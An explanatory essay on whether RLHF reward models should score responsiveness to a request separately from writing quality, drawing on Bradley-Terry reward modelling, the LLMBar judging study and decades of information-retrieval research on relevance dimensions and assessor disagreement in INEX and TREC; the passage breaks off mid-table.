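# Should reward models score responsiveness to the request separately from general response quality?

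## What a reward model scores, and what separating the score would mean

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt (what a user typed) and a response (what an AI system wrote back) and outputs a single number. Developers fit it to human judgments of which responses are better, then use its scores to train the language models behind chat assistants. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It is appealing because people can recognise a helpful answer even though nobody can write a formula for helpfulness.

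A person comparing two responses may prefer one because it does what the request asked or because it is better written. A standard reward model combines both into a single score. Whether developers should judge and model them separately is an open question, and the answer depends partly on what "separately" means.

### From preference labels to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example responses for the model to imitate. They then ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 preference labels, one for each pair, recording which response the annotator judged better. The rankings used to train the reward model covered about 33,000 prompts.

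Anthropic's early method was more conversational. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model and, at each turn, picked the more helpful and honest of two responses. The interface also recorded how strongly they preferred it. The researchers discarded the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally, so the labels didn't distinguish a clear preference from an overwhelming one. Developers now use AI models as annotators too. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the balance of human and AI labels behind the latest models is unknown.

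To get from labels to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on the subject, derives it in two steps. Give every item a positive strength, and let the probability that one item beats another be its share of their combined strength. Then, because a neural network can output any number, positive or negative, write each strength as the exponential of a score. For a prompt x and two responses with scores r₁ and r₂, this gives:

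P(response 1 beats response 2, given x) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

The last expression is the logistic function of the reward gap, r₁ − r₂. A gap of zero means even odds, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the annotator prefers the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 3 means a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimizing a loss, which for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the annotator's choice.

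The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. The two responses in a pair also share a prompt, so training never compares responses to different prompts. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that the training error can fall even if the reward model ignores the prompt, because different prompts usually come with different pairs of responses.

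The label also omits the annotator's reason. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators considered four dimensions of each research report, made one forced choice and explained it in at least one sentence. The researchers used the explanations for quality control and trained only on the choice. A reward model fitted to such data has to infer what the annotators cared about from many choices.

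Once the reward model exists, the developer turns to the policy, which is the language model in training. The policy writes responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. At its core, the InstructGPT recipe maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where y is the response, π(y | x) is the probability the policy gives it, π₀(y | x) is the probability the model gave it before reinforcement learning, and β sets the size of the penalty (0.02 for InstructGPT). The penalty discourages the policy from wandering far from its starting point just to collect a high score. Apart from that brake, the score is all the guidance the policy gets about what people want.

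### One request and four responses

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant for a two-sentence message telling the landlord that the rent will be three days late. Responsiveness is how far a response does what the request asked, including its stated constraints. Here, that means writing two sentences, addressed to the landlord, that say the rent will be three days late. General response quality means the merits a response would keep under many different requests, such as fluency, clarity, organisation and tone. A response can do well or badly on each, which gives four cases.

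| | Well written | Poorly written |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive | "Hello, I wanted to let you know that my rent will be three days late this month. I'm sorry for the delay, and thank you for your patience." | "hi the rent it come 3 day late this month. sorry for trouble it make" |
| Not responsive | "Thank you for taking such good care of the building, which I have loved living in. I have been thinking about how I manage my monthly payments. Would you have time this week to discuss a more flexible arrangement? I would be glad to call whenever suits you." | "flat is good i like. payment maybe we talk other way?? you call when. thanks you" |

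The top-left message should beat the other three, and the bottom-right one should lose to them. The interesting comparison is between the clumsy message that does what the tenant asked and the polished letter that doesn't. The tenant could send the clumsy message, with some embarrassment. The letter is twice the requested length and never tells the landlord that the rent will be late.

Most tenants would presumably choose the clumsy message, but an annotator might not, depending on the instructions. For *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025), four students rated responses from 1 to 5 on a single quality scale, with the factors listed in order of importance: fluency, relevance to the instruction, then substance. That order would favor the polished letter. OpenAI's published instructions for evaluating InstructGPT gave "Writing in clear language"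 and answering the question the user meant to ask as two examples of being helpful, without ranking them.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) present LLMBar, a test built largely from this mixed case. Each of its 419 items pairs a response that follows the instruction with one that departs from it. For one group of items, they took an instruction and found a similar but different one. They then paired a weak model's answer to the original instruction with a stronger source's answer to the similar one. The second answer therefore tends to read better but responds to the wrong request. The researchers report that both people and models are often drawn to the more engaging response. When experts were asked to judge only instruction following, they agreed on 94% of items, compared with 66% and 63% for annotators of two earlier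 general-preference datasets. Part of that difference comes from selection, since the team removed or rewrote pairs that had no objectively better response.

Language models acting as judges did worse. GPT-4, asked to pick the better output, was right on 93.5% of the ordinary items and 73.1% of the adversarial ones, where chance is 50%. Adding rules to its prompt, including one to put honest execution of the instruction first, raised the adversarial figure to 80.8%. Judges built on three weaker models fell below chance. The team had filtered the items to keep those that fooled ChatGPT-based judges, so the scores show that polish can outweigh responsiveness, but not how often it does in ordinary data. *VERA* (2026) reports that small trained judges, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, still score only 65% and 70% on these items.

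### Quality and the prompt

Mao and colleagues divide a reward into two parts and give a way to compute them from a reward model's scores. The prompt-free reward depends on the response alone, while the prompt-related reward can be determined only from the prompt and response together. This division is different from the one between general quality (writing well) and responsiveness (doing what was asked), though the two are easy to confuse.

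Fitting the tone to the reader is a skill of good writing, so it belongs with quality, but nobody can judge it without knowing who the reader is. The apology in the well-written message suits a landlord, but it would sound stiff to a flatmate who had lent the tenant a few coins. A breezy note that would please the flatmate could annoy the landlord. Even grammar can depend on the request, since a novelist may want dialogue for a character who speaks broken English.

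Some failures of responsiveness are visible without the prompt. A response that breaks off in its third word, or that consists only of a refusal, fails nearly every request. A reward model without access to the prompt could give both low scores and usually be right. A score based on the response alone can therefore contain some information about responsiveness, and adding the prompt as an input can still leave a good deal of information about style in the score.

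Correctness doesn't fit neatly into either division. Suppose the message to the landlord added that every country grants tenants a month's grace. That statement would be false under any prompt and in any wording, so it isn't a flaw of style, and the message could still do everything the request asked. But if the message said that the rent would be five days late, the error would be a failure of responsiveness, because it exists only relative to the request, and five days would be accurate for some other tenant. When someone asks a factual question, a false answer is false in itself and also fails to give what the person wanted.

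Researchers have therefore classified correctness differently. Zeng and colleagues count it as part of following the instruction. OpenAI's instructions made truthfulness a separate criterion from helpfulness and harmlessness. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, split the judgment into accuracy, helpfulness and language. They did so after an experiment in which they had GPT-4 write flawed answers to 40 general questions and asked people to choose between them. They summarised the choices as Elo ratings, which are the Bradley-Terry model on another scale.

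Crowdworkers gave a rating of 1025 to full-length answers with several major factual errors, including one that recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress. Correct answers half as long got 970, which implies that the false answers would beat them about 58% of the time. Correct answers with bad grammar got 1015, no better than the false ones. Experts did much better, rating the answers with major errors 892 and those with bad grammar 1108, though their ratings rest on only 200 comparisons. The crowdworkers seem mostly not to have checked the facts, which takes more effort than noticing bad grammar.

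Scoring responsiveness and quality separately would not by itself stop a reward model from preferring a fluent but wrong answer. Bai and colleagues give an example in which a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one response, the assistant admits to not knowing the answer. The other response is detailed and fluent but subtly wrong about the number of electors, and their reward model strongly preferred it. Because that response addresses the question and reads well, it could score high on both measures unless someone also checks the facts.

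### Three meanings of "separate"

A developer can separate the two judgments when questioning annotators, building the reward model or training the policy. Separating them at one stage does not require separating them at the others.

Separate scoring is easiest to picture when annotators answer separate questions. For *IndoPref* (2025), an Indonesian preference dataset, annotators rated every response for relevance and for fluency, and also picked the one they liked best overall. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), annotators compared 30 pairs of texts on how well they followed the constraints and, separately, on how well they were written. Under the stricter instructions in *PADMÉ* (2026), annotators judge conversations with AI agents on a single named criterion and ignore everything else, even if the conversation that is better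 on that criterion fails its task.

A developer can sometimes check responsiveness automatically. Lambert's *Lecture 8* gives the prompt "Describe the ocean. Respond in all lowercase." A model answers the prompt once with its second sentence and once without it, a short program checks the responses for capital letters, and the one that follows the instruction becomes the preferred response. The landlord request is harder to check this way. A program can count two sentences, but a reader has to judge whether they break the news about the rent.

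A reward model usually ends in a layer that produces one number, and making it produce two is a small change to the code. Finding training data for each number is harder. Annotators' answers to separate questions would work, but a developer can collect those answers and still train a single output. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's contractors marked whether a response failed to follow the instruction and separately graded its overall quality, but the reward model learned only from rankings of the responses.

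Bai and colleagues went further, gathering judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness in separate tasks and training one reward model on the mixture. Models trained mainly on one kind of judgment did much worse than chance on the other, but a model trained on both handled both, and larger models did so better. So a single score can reflect two criteria if the training data cover both. The parallel with responsiveness and quality is loose, though, because it is clear from a request for help planning a bank robbery that harm is the issue, whereas nothing in the landlord request shows whether an annotator will be swayed by polish.

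In training, whether the scores stay separate depends on how the developer combines them into the reward the policy receives. Suppose a reward model produces a responsiveness score and a quality score, and the developer adds them with equal weight. A response can then make up for a lost point of responsiveness with an extra point of quality, and the policy is again optimizing a single number. To keep the signals apart, the developer could count quality only for responses that pass a test of responsiveness, so that the polished letter would gain nothing from its polish.

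### The case for one overall judgment

People use a response as a whole, so whether the tenant sends the message, edits it or gives up on it depends on its responsiveness and quality together. OpenAI told contractors to settle borderline cases by asking which output they would rather receive from an assistant trying to help them with the task. That question is close to what a developer wants to know, and adding up partial scores is not guaranteed to give the same answer.

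The right balance also changes with the request. A tenant in a hurry can accept bad grammar in a message about rent. Someone who asks for a cover letter of at most 300 words would probably prefer a superb one of 310 words to a dull one of 290, but would prefer the dull one if the application form cuts off at 300. Someone who asks for a short poem about a goldfish mostly wants good writing. An annotator who reads the request can adjust the balance each time, while a fixed formula for combining two scores applies the same balance to every request. The Bradley-Terry model allows a single score to adjust as the annotator does, since the score is a function of the prompt as well as the response and can weigh polish heavily for poems and lightly for messages about rent.

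Bai and colleagues argue that human feedback has its greatest advantage where people have complex intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize". They let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. A list of separate criteria brings back some of the formalizing that preference labels were supposed to avoid, and it probably costs more, because every extra question takes annotators' time. Lambert puts a smaller contract for preference data at around $500,000.

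The weak point in this argument is that the person giving the overall judgment is usually not the person who made the request. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors had to infer what users wanted from the prompt alone and may have inferred wrongly. An annotator who prefers the polished letter does not have to deal with the landlord. If annotators weigh responsiveness much as users would, their overall choices already reflect the right trade-off, and splitting the judgment adds expense with little benefit. If good prose sways them more than it would sway the tenant, the labels will contain that error, and the developer cannot detect it from the choice between two messages alone. The developer could detect it if annotators also recorded whether each message tells the landlord that the rent will be late.

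## How information retrieval split relevance into several qualities

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search, ran into a similar problem in the 1960s. They evaluate a search system by asking human assessors which documents are relevant to a request. Relevance is the relation between a document and a person's information need. Like a preference label, a relevance judgment doesn't include the reasons for it. An assessor may reject a document because it is on the wrong subject, or because it is confusing, untrustworthy or contains nothing new.

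Researchers call being on the right subject "topicality". It is the closest concept in search to responsiveness, but it is easier to satisfy. The polished letter to the landlord is on topic because it is about rent payments, but it doesn't do what the tenant asked. Much of the research on relevance has tried to find out what else affects people's judgments of it, and whether they can judge those qualities separately.

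### From forty variables to two stages

*Relevance* (Mizzaro, 1997), a history of the concept covering about 160 papers, names two 1967 projects as the most important early work. Rees and Schultz found about 40 variables that affect judgments of relevance. Cuadra and Katter found 38, among them a document's style, difficulty and specificity. Many of the variables had nothing to do with the document, such as the judge's knowledge of the subject, the wording of the request and the kind of rating scale used. Rees and Schultz found that judges became stricter as they received more information, and Cuadra and Katter's results cast doubt on whether people could judge relevance reliably.

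Later researchers asked searchers how they judged relevance. In 1993 Cool, Belkin and Kantor collected 60 criteria from about 300 people, and a year later Schamber observed that new studies were adding very few. In *Multidimensional Relevance Modeling via Psychometrics and Crowdsourcing* (2014), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues objected that it may be virtually impossible to have people rate so many qualities. They added that many criteria overlapped and that researchers had given the same quality different names, such as "utility" and "usefulness". Some criteria, such as how easy a document is to obtain, describe the search system rather than the document.

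In 1982, Boyce had listed only two qualities, topicality and informativeness. On this account, people judge whether a document is on topic before they consider its other merits. Boyce wanted search systems to work in the same order, gathering all the on-topic documents and then picking out the informative ones. In 1994, Soergel described three stages. A document is topically relevant if it could in principle help answer the question, pertinent if the person can also understand and use it, and useful if it also contains something new to that person.

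Topicality acts as a gate in both schemes, so a document on the wrong subject gets no credit for its other qualities. The evidence that topicality is important is stronger than the evidence that people judge it first. When Wang had 25 searchers think aloud in 1994, topicality ranked highest among their criteria, but a criterion can carry the most weight without stopping the others from counting.

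### Five qualities from the rules of conversation

Xu and Chen set out to test a theory of relevance statistically in *Relevance Judgment* (2006). They started from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that people in a conversation expect one another to keep to the point, tell the truth, speak clearly and give neither too little information nor too much. From this they took five qualities that a document might need. Zhang and colleagues later tested the same five by having people rate their agreement with statements like these:

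| Quality | What it covers | Example statement |
|---|---|---|
| Topicality | Whether the document is on the subject of the search | "The topic of this passage relates to the information I am looking for." |
| Reliability | Whether the reader believes it | "I think the information in this passage is wrong." |
| Understandability | Whether the reader can follow it | "I'm able to follow the content of this passage with little effort." |
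| Scope | Whether its breadth and depth suit the need | "The information in this passage is either too general or too specific." |
| Novelty | Whether it tells the reader anything new | "The information in this passage is very new to me." |

Understandability is closest to general response quality. Scope is closer to responsiveness, because whether a text is too general depends on what the person wanted.

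In Xu and Chen's study, students chose one of four search scenarios and looked for as much information as they could find. Each student then picked two web pages they had read for at least a minute and filled in a questionnaire about each, with questions on the five qualities and on relevance itself. From the answers, Xu and Chen estimated how much each quality contributed to the students' judgments of relevance. Topicality and novelty contributed equally, reliability and understandability contributed less, and scope made no meaningful difference.

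By this estimate, whether a page was on topic explained no more of the verdict than whether it told the student something new. But the design probably understated how much topicality mattered. The students picked the pages themselves, so most were relevant and few can have been far off topic. A quality that hardly varies can't explain much of the variation in the verdicts.

### Several questions for each quality

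Zhang and colleagues liked the framework but distrusted the statistics, so they rebuilt the study using standard methods from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental traits and attitudes. A single answer is a noisy measurement because the person may have misread the question or tend to agree with everything. Psychometricians therefore ask about the same quality several times in different words and look for what the answers have in common.

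The team first had ten graduate students answer draft questions and restate each one in their own words, which showed that some were unclear. After a pilot with 86 people, they recruited 502 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker chose one of three scenarios: planning to lose weight fast, taking a seven-day holiday in China, or writing a paper about smartphones and society. The worker then read one web page and rated the statements about it from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). For each scenario, the team had picked ten pages, one from each tenth of Google's results, to include both good and poor matches.

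Some pairs of statements meant nearly the same thing, and the researchers required the answers to differ by at most one point. Other pairs were opposites, such as one statement calling the passage easy to understand and another calling it difficult. For these, the researchers reversed the scale for the negative statement, so that a 2 became a 6, and required an exact match. Someone who clicks "agree" all the way down the page passes the first check and fails the second. The checks suit subjective questions because they need neither a correct answer nor a second person's opinion. The checks removed 118 workers, nearly a quarter, and left 384.

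The next question was whether the answers fell into five groups, as the theory predicts, or into fewer. The team used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden variables, called factors, that could account for the correlations among many answers. It took five steps:

1. Using 150 of the workers, calculate how strongly the answers to each question correlate with the answers to every other. Questions about the same quality should rise and fall together.
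2. Work out how much of the variation each successive factor would explain, and do the same for random data of the same size. Keep only the factors that explain more than their random counterparts. Five did.
3. Estimate how strongly each question is tied to each factor, a figure known as its loading, while allowing the factors to correlate with one another.
4. Discard questions with weak loadings, questions tied almost as strongly to a second factor, and questions whose wording doesn't fit their factor. Three questions per quality remained, with loadings between 0.52 and 0.94.
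5. Take the other 234 workers and test whether the resulting structure fits their answers better than rival structures do.

Zhang and colleagues criticized almost every stage of Xu and Chen's analysis. Xu and Chen had looked for factors in only 72 page evaluations, too few for stable correlations. Their technique condenses answers into summary scores and isn't suited to uncovering the qualities behind them. It also forced the factors to be uncorrelated, although the data showed that they were correlated. When estimating the contribution of each quality, Xu and Chen treated the questionnaire scores as free of measurement error, and they didn't compare their model with any alternative.

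The comparison in the fifth step is the most useful for deciding whether to split a judgment, because it tests whether people answer every question from one overall impression of a page. Zhang and colleagues compared a model in which a single factor, relevance, explains all fifteen answers with a model that has five separate qualities, tied together by a general relevance factor above them. On an index where 0 means no better than treating the questions as unrelated and 1 means a perfect fit, the single-factor model scored 0.56 and the five-quality model scored 0.94, so one overall impression could not account for the answers.

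The qualities overlapped, with the highest correlation, 0.54, between topicality and reliability. Topicality and understandability, the pair most like responsiveness and quality, correlated at only 0.26, so either one accounts for about 7% of the variation in the other. Novelty correlated negatively with understandability (−0.21), as expected if unfamiliar material is harder to follow.

Two features of the questionnaire may have affected these figures. The consistency checks removed people who answered matching statements differently, so the remaining answers about the same quality were bound to agree, which makes the groups look tidier. Whether the statements were worded positively or negatively may also have mattered. All the final statements about reliability and scope were negative, as were two of the three about topicality, and these three qualities had the three highest correlations.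 The understandability statements were all positive, so some of the distance between topicality and understandability might come from how people respond to negative sentences.

Zhang and colleagues inferred the general relevance factor from what the five qualities had in common, without asking anyone whether a page was relevant. What the qualities had in common could also include a halo effect, where people's overall impression of a page affects how they judge its particular qualities. Topicality had the strongest tie to this common factor, followed by understandability and reliability. Scope had a weak tie and novelty had none.

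That seems to contradict Xu and Chen, who found novelty as important as topicality. Zhang and colleagues suggest several causes, including different topics, a different population and workers who judged assigned pages instead of pages they had found themselves. The two teams also measured different things. Xu and Chen estimated how well each quality predicted the verdicts people gave. In the later model, a quality counts only to the extent that it varies with the others, and novelty correlated weakly and positively with two of them and negatively with the other two. Novelty could matter a great deal to searchers and still be unrelated to the common factor.

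### Two grades for one relation

Answering fifteen questions per document is a lot of work for someone with hundreds of documents to judge. INEX, a campaign that began evaluating search systems in 2002, asked its assessors for two grades instead. The systems searched documents in XML, a format that marks out sections and paragraphs, and could return part of an article, so assessors had to consider both whether a passage covered the subject and whether it was the right size.

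Piwowarski, Trotman and Lalmas, who all helped to run the campaign, describe how the grades changed in *Sound and Complete Relevance Assessment for XML Retrieval*. In 2002, assessors graded topical relevance and also recorded whether a passage was too small, too large or an exact fit. Many misunderstood the second scale. They had expected the answer to fill a section, so they marked a subsection as too small even when it fully answered the question.

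From 2003, INEX graded passages from 0 to 3 on both exhaustivity, how much of the subject they cover, and specificity, how closely they keep to it. A long article that explains everything about a subject among much else would be highly exhaustive but only marginally specific. A paragraph on one small aspect of the subject would be the reverse. As defined, the two qualities are easy to tell apart, and within a document one tends to fall as the other rises, since adding text to a passage can only increase what it covers but often brings in other matter.

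*Users and Assessors in the Context of INEX* (Pehcevski, Thom and Vercoustre, 2005) examined how ordinary users applied the grades. About 50 people judged passages on each of two topics, the side effects of virtual reality and a comparison of the programming languages Java and Python, with 30 minutes per search task. When users judged a passage relevant on the first topic, they gave it the same grade on both scales 61% of the time. If they had chosen the two grades independently, with the same overall mix of grades, the grades would have matched only about 35% of the time. On the second topic, the grades matched about half the time, compared with roughly a third by chance.

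Pehcevski and colleagues concluded that users perceived the two dimensions as one and that choosing both grades at once was too difficult. They suspected that many people had missed an important rule: a passage gets the top grade for specificity only if it contains nothing irrelevant. The statistics alone don't prove confusion, because the best passages may have been both thorough and focused. The link was also weaker on the second topic, and two topics are a small sample.

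The official assessor for the virtual-reality topic kept the two grades separate, most often grading relevant passages as fairly exhaustive but only marginally specific, which suits long articles that touch on many subjects. INEX assessors took a week on average to judge a topic, so some of the users' difficulty may have come from haste and inexperience. But assessors also had trouble with the scheme. Two assessors judging the same topic seldom gave the same pair of grades, and INEX's organisers accepted that the dimensions were hard to distinguish.

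As a remedy, Pehcevski and colleagues proposed a single scale with four values: not relevant, too broad, too narrow and just right. If only one subsection of an article is relevant, that subsection is just right, and the section and article around it are too broad. A judge would decide whether a passage is relevant and then compare it with the larger and smaller passages in the same document, instead of rating its focus on an abstract scale.

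INEX instead stopped asking people to grade specificity. Fuhr, Lalmas and colleagues announced a new assessment procedure in *INEX 2005 Workshop Pre-Proceedings* (2005), and Piwowarski and colleagues explain how it worked. From 2005, assessors highlighted the relevant text in a document, and the organisers calculated specificity as the proportion of text highlighted. If an assessor highlighted 300 words of a 400-word section, the section's specificity would be 0.75.

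Assessors still graded exhaustivity in 2005, with a special mark for fragments too small to mean anything alone, such as one italicised word in a relevant sentence. In 2006, INEX reduced exhaustivity to two values, 0 and 1. Piwowarski and colleagues found highlighting the most reliable of the three methods INEX had tried. Highlighting kept the distinction between covering a subject and keeping to it, but assessors only had to mark the relevant text and no longer had to think about both.

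### Why five qualities separated and two merged

These studies are consistent with the idea that people can judge qualities separately when each has its own concrete questions, but mix them up when giving abstract grades. They don't establish it, because the studies also covered different qualities, and none tested the same qualities with both methods. Exhaustivity and specificity both describe how a passage relates to the subject. Topicality, understandability and reliability are much less alike, so people might have separated them on simple scales too.

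The best clue comes from scope, the quality in Zhang and colleagues' list that most resembles specificity, since both concern whether a passage contains the right amount for the need. Scope was measured with three concrete statements about being too broad or too narrow. It formed its own group and correlated with topicality at only 0.34, which suggests that better questions help even when two qualities are closely related. The comparison is loose, however, because the workers judged whole pages and the INEX users judged nested parts of articles.

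If exhaustivity and specificity were hard to separate because they are so similar, responsiveness and writing quality should be easier to separate. Two aspects of responsiveness may be harder to separate, namely whether a message includes everything the tenant requested and whether it leaves out everything else. These are nearly the same as exhaustivity and specificity, and an annotator grading "completeness" and "focus" from 0 to 3 could easily give both the same score.

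People can give linked answers even to distinct, concrete questions. In *Modelling Dynamic Interactions Between Relevance Dimensions*, Uprety, Dehdashti and colleagues (2019) showed about 300 people the same three search results. They asked whether each result was on topic, then whether it was easy to understand and whether the person would rely on it. Half the group answered the last two questions in reverse order. Among people who found the first result on topic and easy to understand, 59% would rely on it, compared with 37% of those who found it on topic but hard to understand. For the second result, the figures were 83% and 53%.

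Everyone here judged the same text, so the correlation can't come from some pages being better than others in several ways, as it could in Zhang and colleagues' data. Confusion may have made readers less trusting, or some readers may have known more about the subject. Uprety and colleagues suspect that people who distrusted the text made less effort to understand it.

The order of the questions had little measurable effect. When people answered the question about understanding first, the share who found a result both on topic and reliable changed by 4 to 8 percentage points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. Changing the order therefore wouldn't remove the link. The researchers had deliberately made the results ambiguous, and with clearer texts, one judgment might affect the other less.

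Separate measurements can also be wrong. The reliability statements record whether a reader believes a page, so the crowdworkers who preferred long, false answers in Wu and Aji's experiment would presumably have rated those answers reliable. Factor analysis can show that people distinguish belief from clarity, but not that their beliefs are correct.

### Relevance as a single judgment

Some researchers think that splitting relevance into qualities misrepresents it. Mizzaro reports Froehlich's view that relevance is a natural category, which people learn through experience and not from a definition, so someone can recognise a relevant document without adding up its qualities. Harter went further in 1992 and argued that a document can be relevant without being on topic. A searcher with a question about one subject may get the decisive idea from a document about another. If that is right, a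 document shouldn't be ruled out as irrelevant just because it is off topic.

Some evidence also suggests that the distinction makes little practical difference. In an artificial setting, Regazzi found no significant difference between people's judgments of topicality and of overall usefulness. Saracevic and three colleagues found that the two corresponded well in a large study of searching. Su's results suggest that the distinction does matter. Seven of 20 measures of a search system correlated with how successful users judged their searches to be, but the share of retrieved documents that were relevant did not. Two judgments can also agree on most documents and differ on the ones that matter. The polished letter to the landlord is a problem because it is an exception to the usual agreement between responsiveness and good writing.

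The holistic view is stronger on how to combine the qualities. Novelty mattered as much as topicality to students trying to learn all they could about a subject, but it would presumably matter little to someone looking up a train time. This is a reason not to fix the weights in advance, but researchers can still ask about the individual qualities. Xu and Chen asked about the qualities and the overall judgment together, so they could estimate the weights from the answers.

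Neither team tested Boyce's gate, however. Both used additive models, in which extra clarity can make up for a lack of topicality. To test whether readers really judge pages that way, researchers would need well-written pages on the wrong subject and an overall verdict on each. Xu and Chen collected verdicts but had few such pages. Zhang and colleagues probably had more, but they didn't ask for a verdict.

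## Disagreement among search assessors and among preference annotators

The first attempt to compare search methods failed because the assessors couldn't agree. Saracevic (2008) recounts in *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results* how two groups in the early 1950s indexed the same 15,000 documents with competing methods, searched them for 98 requests and each judged the results. After looking at each other's choices, they still agreed on only 31% of the relevant documents, and the test ended there. Later researchers avoided the dispute by having one person judge each request, so disagreement between assessors remained but went unrecorded.

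Search researchers found that disagreement among assessors usually does little harm when the aim is to compare search systems, provided the assessors make different mistakes. People who label AI responses also disagree, but if they all like polished writing, they share a mistake and the finding doesn't apply.

### How TREC compares search systems

Most of the evidence comes from TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since 1992. TREC gives every participating team the same documents and the same topics, which are statements of what somebody wants to know. Many topics include a narrative, which Hawking, Thistlewaite and Harman describe as a paragraph that gives the background and specifies more precisely which documents are relevant. A narrative for a topic on late rent might exclude documents about commercial leases.

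The people who judge the documents also write the topics. Banks, Over and Zhang describe them as retired information analysts, each of whom proposes ten candidate topics and searches the collection for related documents. The teams then submit their systems' ranked lists of documents for each topic. The collection is too large to read in full, so NIST pools the top documents from every list, typically the first 100. One assessor, normally the topic's author, judges everything in the pool, and documents outside it count as not relevant.

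The early TRECs scored systems by mean average precision. For each topic, an evaluator goes down the system's ranked list and, at each relevant document, notes what fraction of the documents so far are relevant. If a topic has two relevant documents and the system ranks them first and fourth, the fractions are 1/1 and 2/4, and their average is 0.75. A relevant document the system missed counts as zero. The final score is the average over all topics.

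### Voorhees's second and third opinions

Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, tested whether different assessors would have changed the results. For each of the 49 topics in TREC-4, two secondary assessors judged up to 200 documents that the topic's author had called relevant and up to 200 that the author had rejected. Fourteen assessors took part, according to NIST's slide *Experiment 1*. Voorhees left out one topic for which a secondary assessor had found nothing relevant.

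Overlap measures agreement between two assessors as the number of documents both judged relevant, divided by the number at least one judged relevant. If one assessor judges 10 documents relevant, another judges 8 relevant, and 6 of these are the same, then at least one of them judged 12 documents relevant and the overlap is 6/12, or 0.5. Documents that both rejected are left out because most documents are irrelevant to most topics, so counting them would make agreement look high.

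On TREC-4, the topic's author had an overlap of 0.42 with one secondary assessor and 0.49 with the other, so in each pair, both people accepted fewer than half of the documents that at least one of them accepted. Agreement was much lower on some topics. A class blog post, *26-Sep Voorhees* (2013), quotes the paper on Topic 219, where the topic's author accepted 133 documents. One secondary assessor rejected 78 of them and the other rejected all 133.

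Voorhees then compared the system rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of pairs of systems that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It equals 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. For example, if one assessor's judgments rank four systems A, B, C, D and another's rank them A, C, B, D, five of the six pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

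With three assessors for each of 48 topics, there are 3⁴⁸ ways to pick one assessor per topic. Voorhees sampled 100,000 of these combinations and ranked 33 systems under different sets of judgments. NIST's *Consistency*, another slide, gives the mean tau between rankings as 0.938. The 33 systems form 528 pairs, so on average only about 16 pairs change order between two rankings. The slide lists similar results for other sets of queries, other measures and other types of assessor.

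A second experiment, on TREC-6, used assessors with a different background. A team at the University of Waterloo had judged more than 13,000 documents while preparing its own entry, and Voorhees compared its judgments with the official ones. The overlap was lower, at 0.33, but the relative performance of the 74 systems was again stable.

### Why the rankings held, and when they didn't

According to the passage from Voorhees's paper quoted on the class blog, one reason is that TREC averages scores over many topics, so an assessor's odd reading that favours one system on one topic may be offset by another assessor's odd reading that favours a different system on the next. Another reason is that people disagree mostly about borderline documents, which systems tend to rank below those everyone accepts.

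Other studies in Saracevic's review fit the first explanation. In 1992, Burgin compared six ways of representing documents under four sets of judgments. Results averaged over 100 queries did not differ noticeably between the sets, but results for many individual queries did. In 1996, Wallis and Thom compared two techniques on only seven queries, and the winner changed with the assessor. The two techniques had also scored close together, so a small change in scores could reverse their order.

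The stability also depends on which documents count toward the score. In Voorhees (2001), *Evaluation by Highly Relevant Documents*, assessors named the best page for each topic and often disagreed. When Voorhees scored systems only on whether they found the best page, the results varied widely from one assessor to another, because one choice per topic leaves much less to average than a hundred judgments do.

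Even in the stable cases, only the order of the systems was stable. Voorhees stresses in the lecture slides *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* that absolute scores change with the assessor and mean little by themselves. A stable order is enough for TREC, whose purpose is to find out which system is better, but RLHF also uses the sizes of the differences between scores.

### A repeat with modern search systems

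Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated the experiment on the 2019 TREC Deep Learning track, a popular test for neural search systems. Its 43 queries came from Bing's search logs and have no description or narrative. Eight academics who study search served as new annotators, two for each query, and graded short passages as non-relevant, related, highly relevant or perfectly relevant.

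The overlap was only 0.15, yet the mean tau was 0.897. Much of the fall in overlap comes from the finer scale, on which two people now disagree if one calls a passage highly relevant and the other calls it perfectly relevant. Reducing the grades to relevant and not relevant raised overlap to between 0.45 and 0.48. That is close to Voorhees's level, but the comparison is rough because Parry and colleagues define overlap as matching judgments divided by all judgments, which would also count agreement that a passage is irrelevant.

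They credit Voorhees with an overlap of 0.36 and a tau of 0.890, which differ from the TREC-4 figures. Several numbers from the original study are in circulation, and they describe different comparisons:

| Judgments compared | Overlap | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| TREC-4, topic's author and each secondary assessor | 0.42 and 0.49 | 0.938 (mean over mixed sets of judgments) |
| TREC-4, the same pairs, estimated for the whole pool | 0.30 and 0.35 | |
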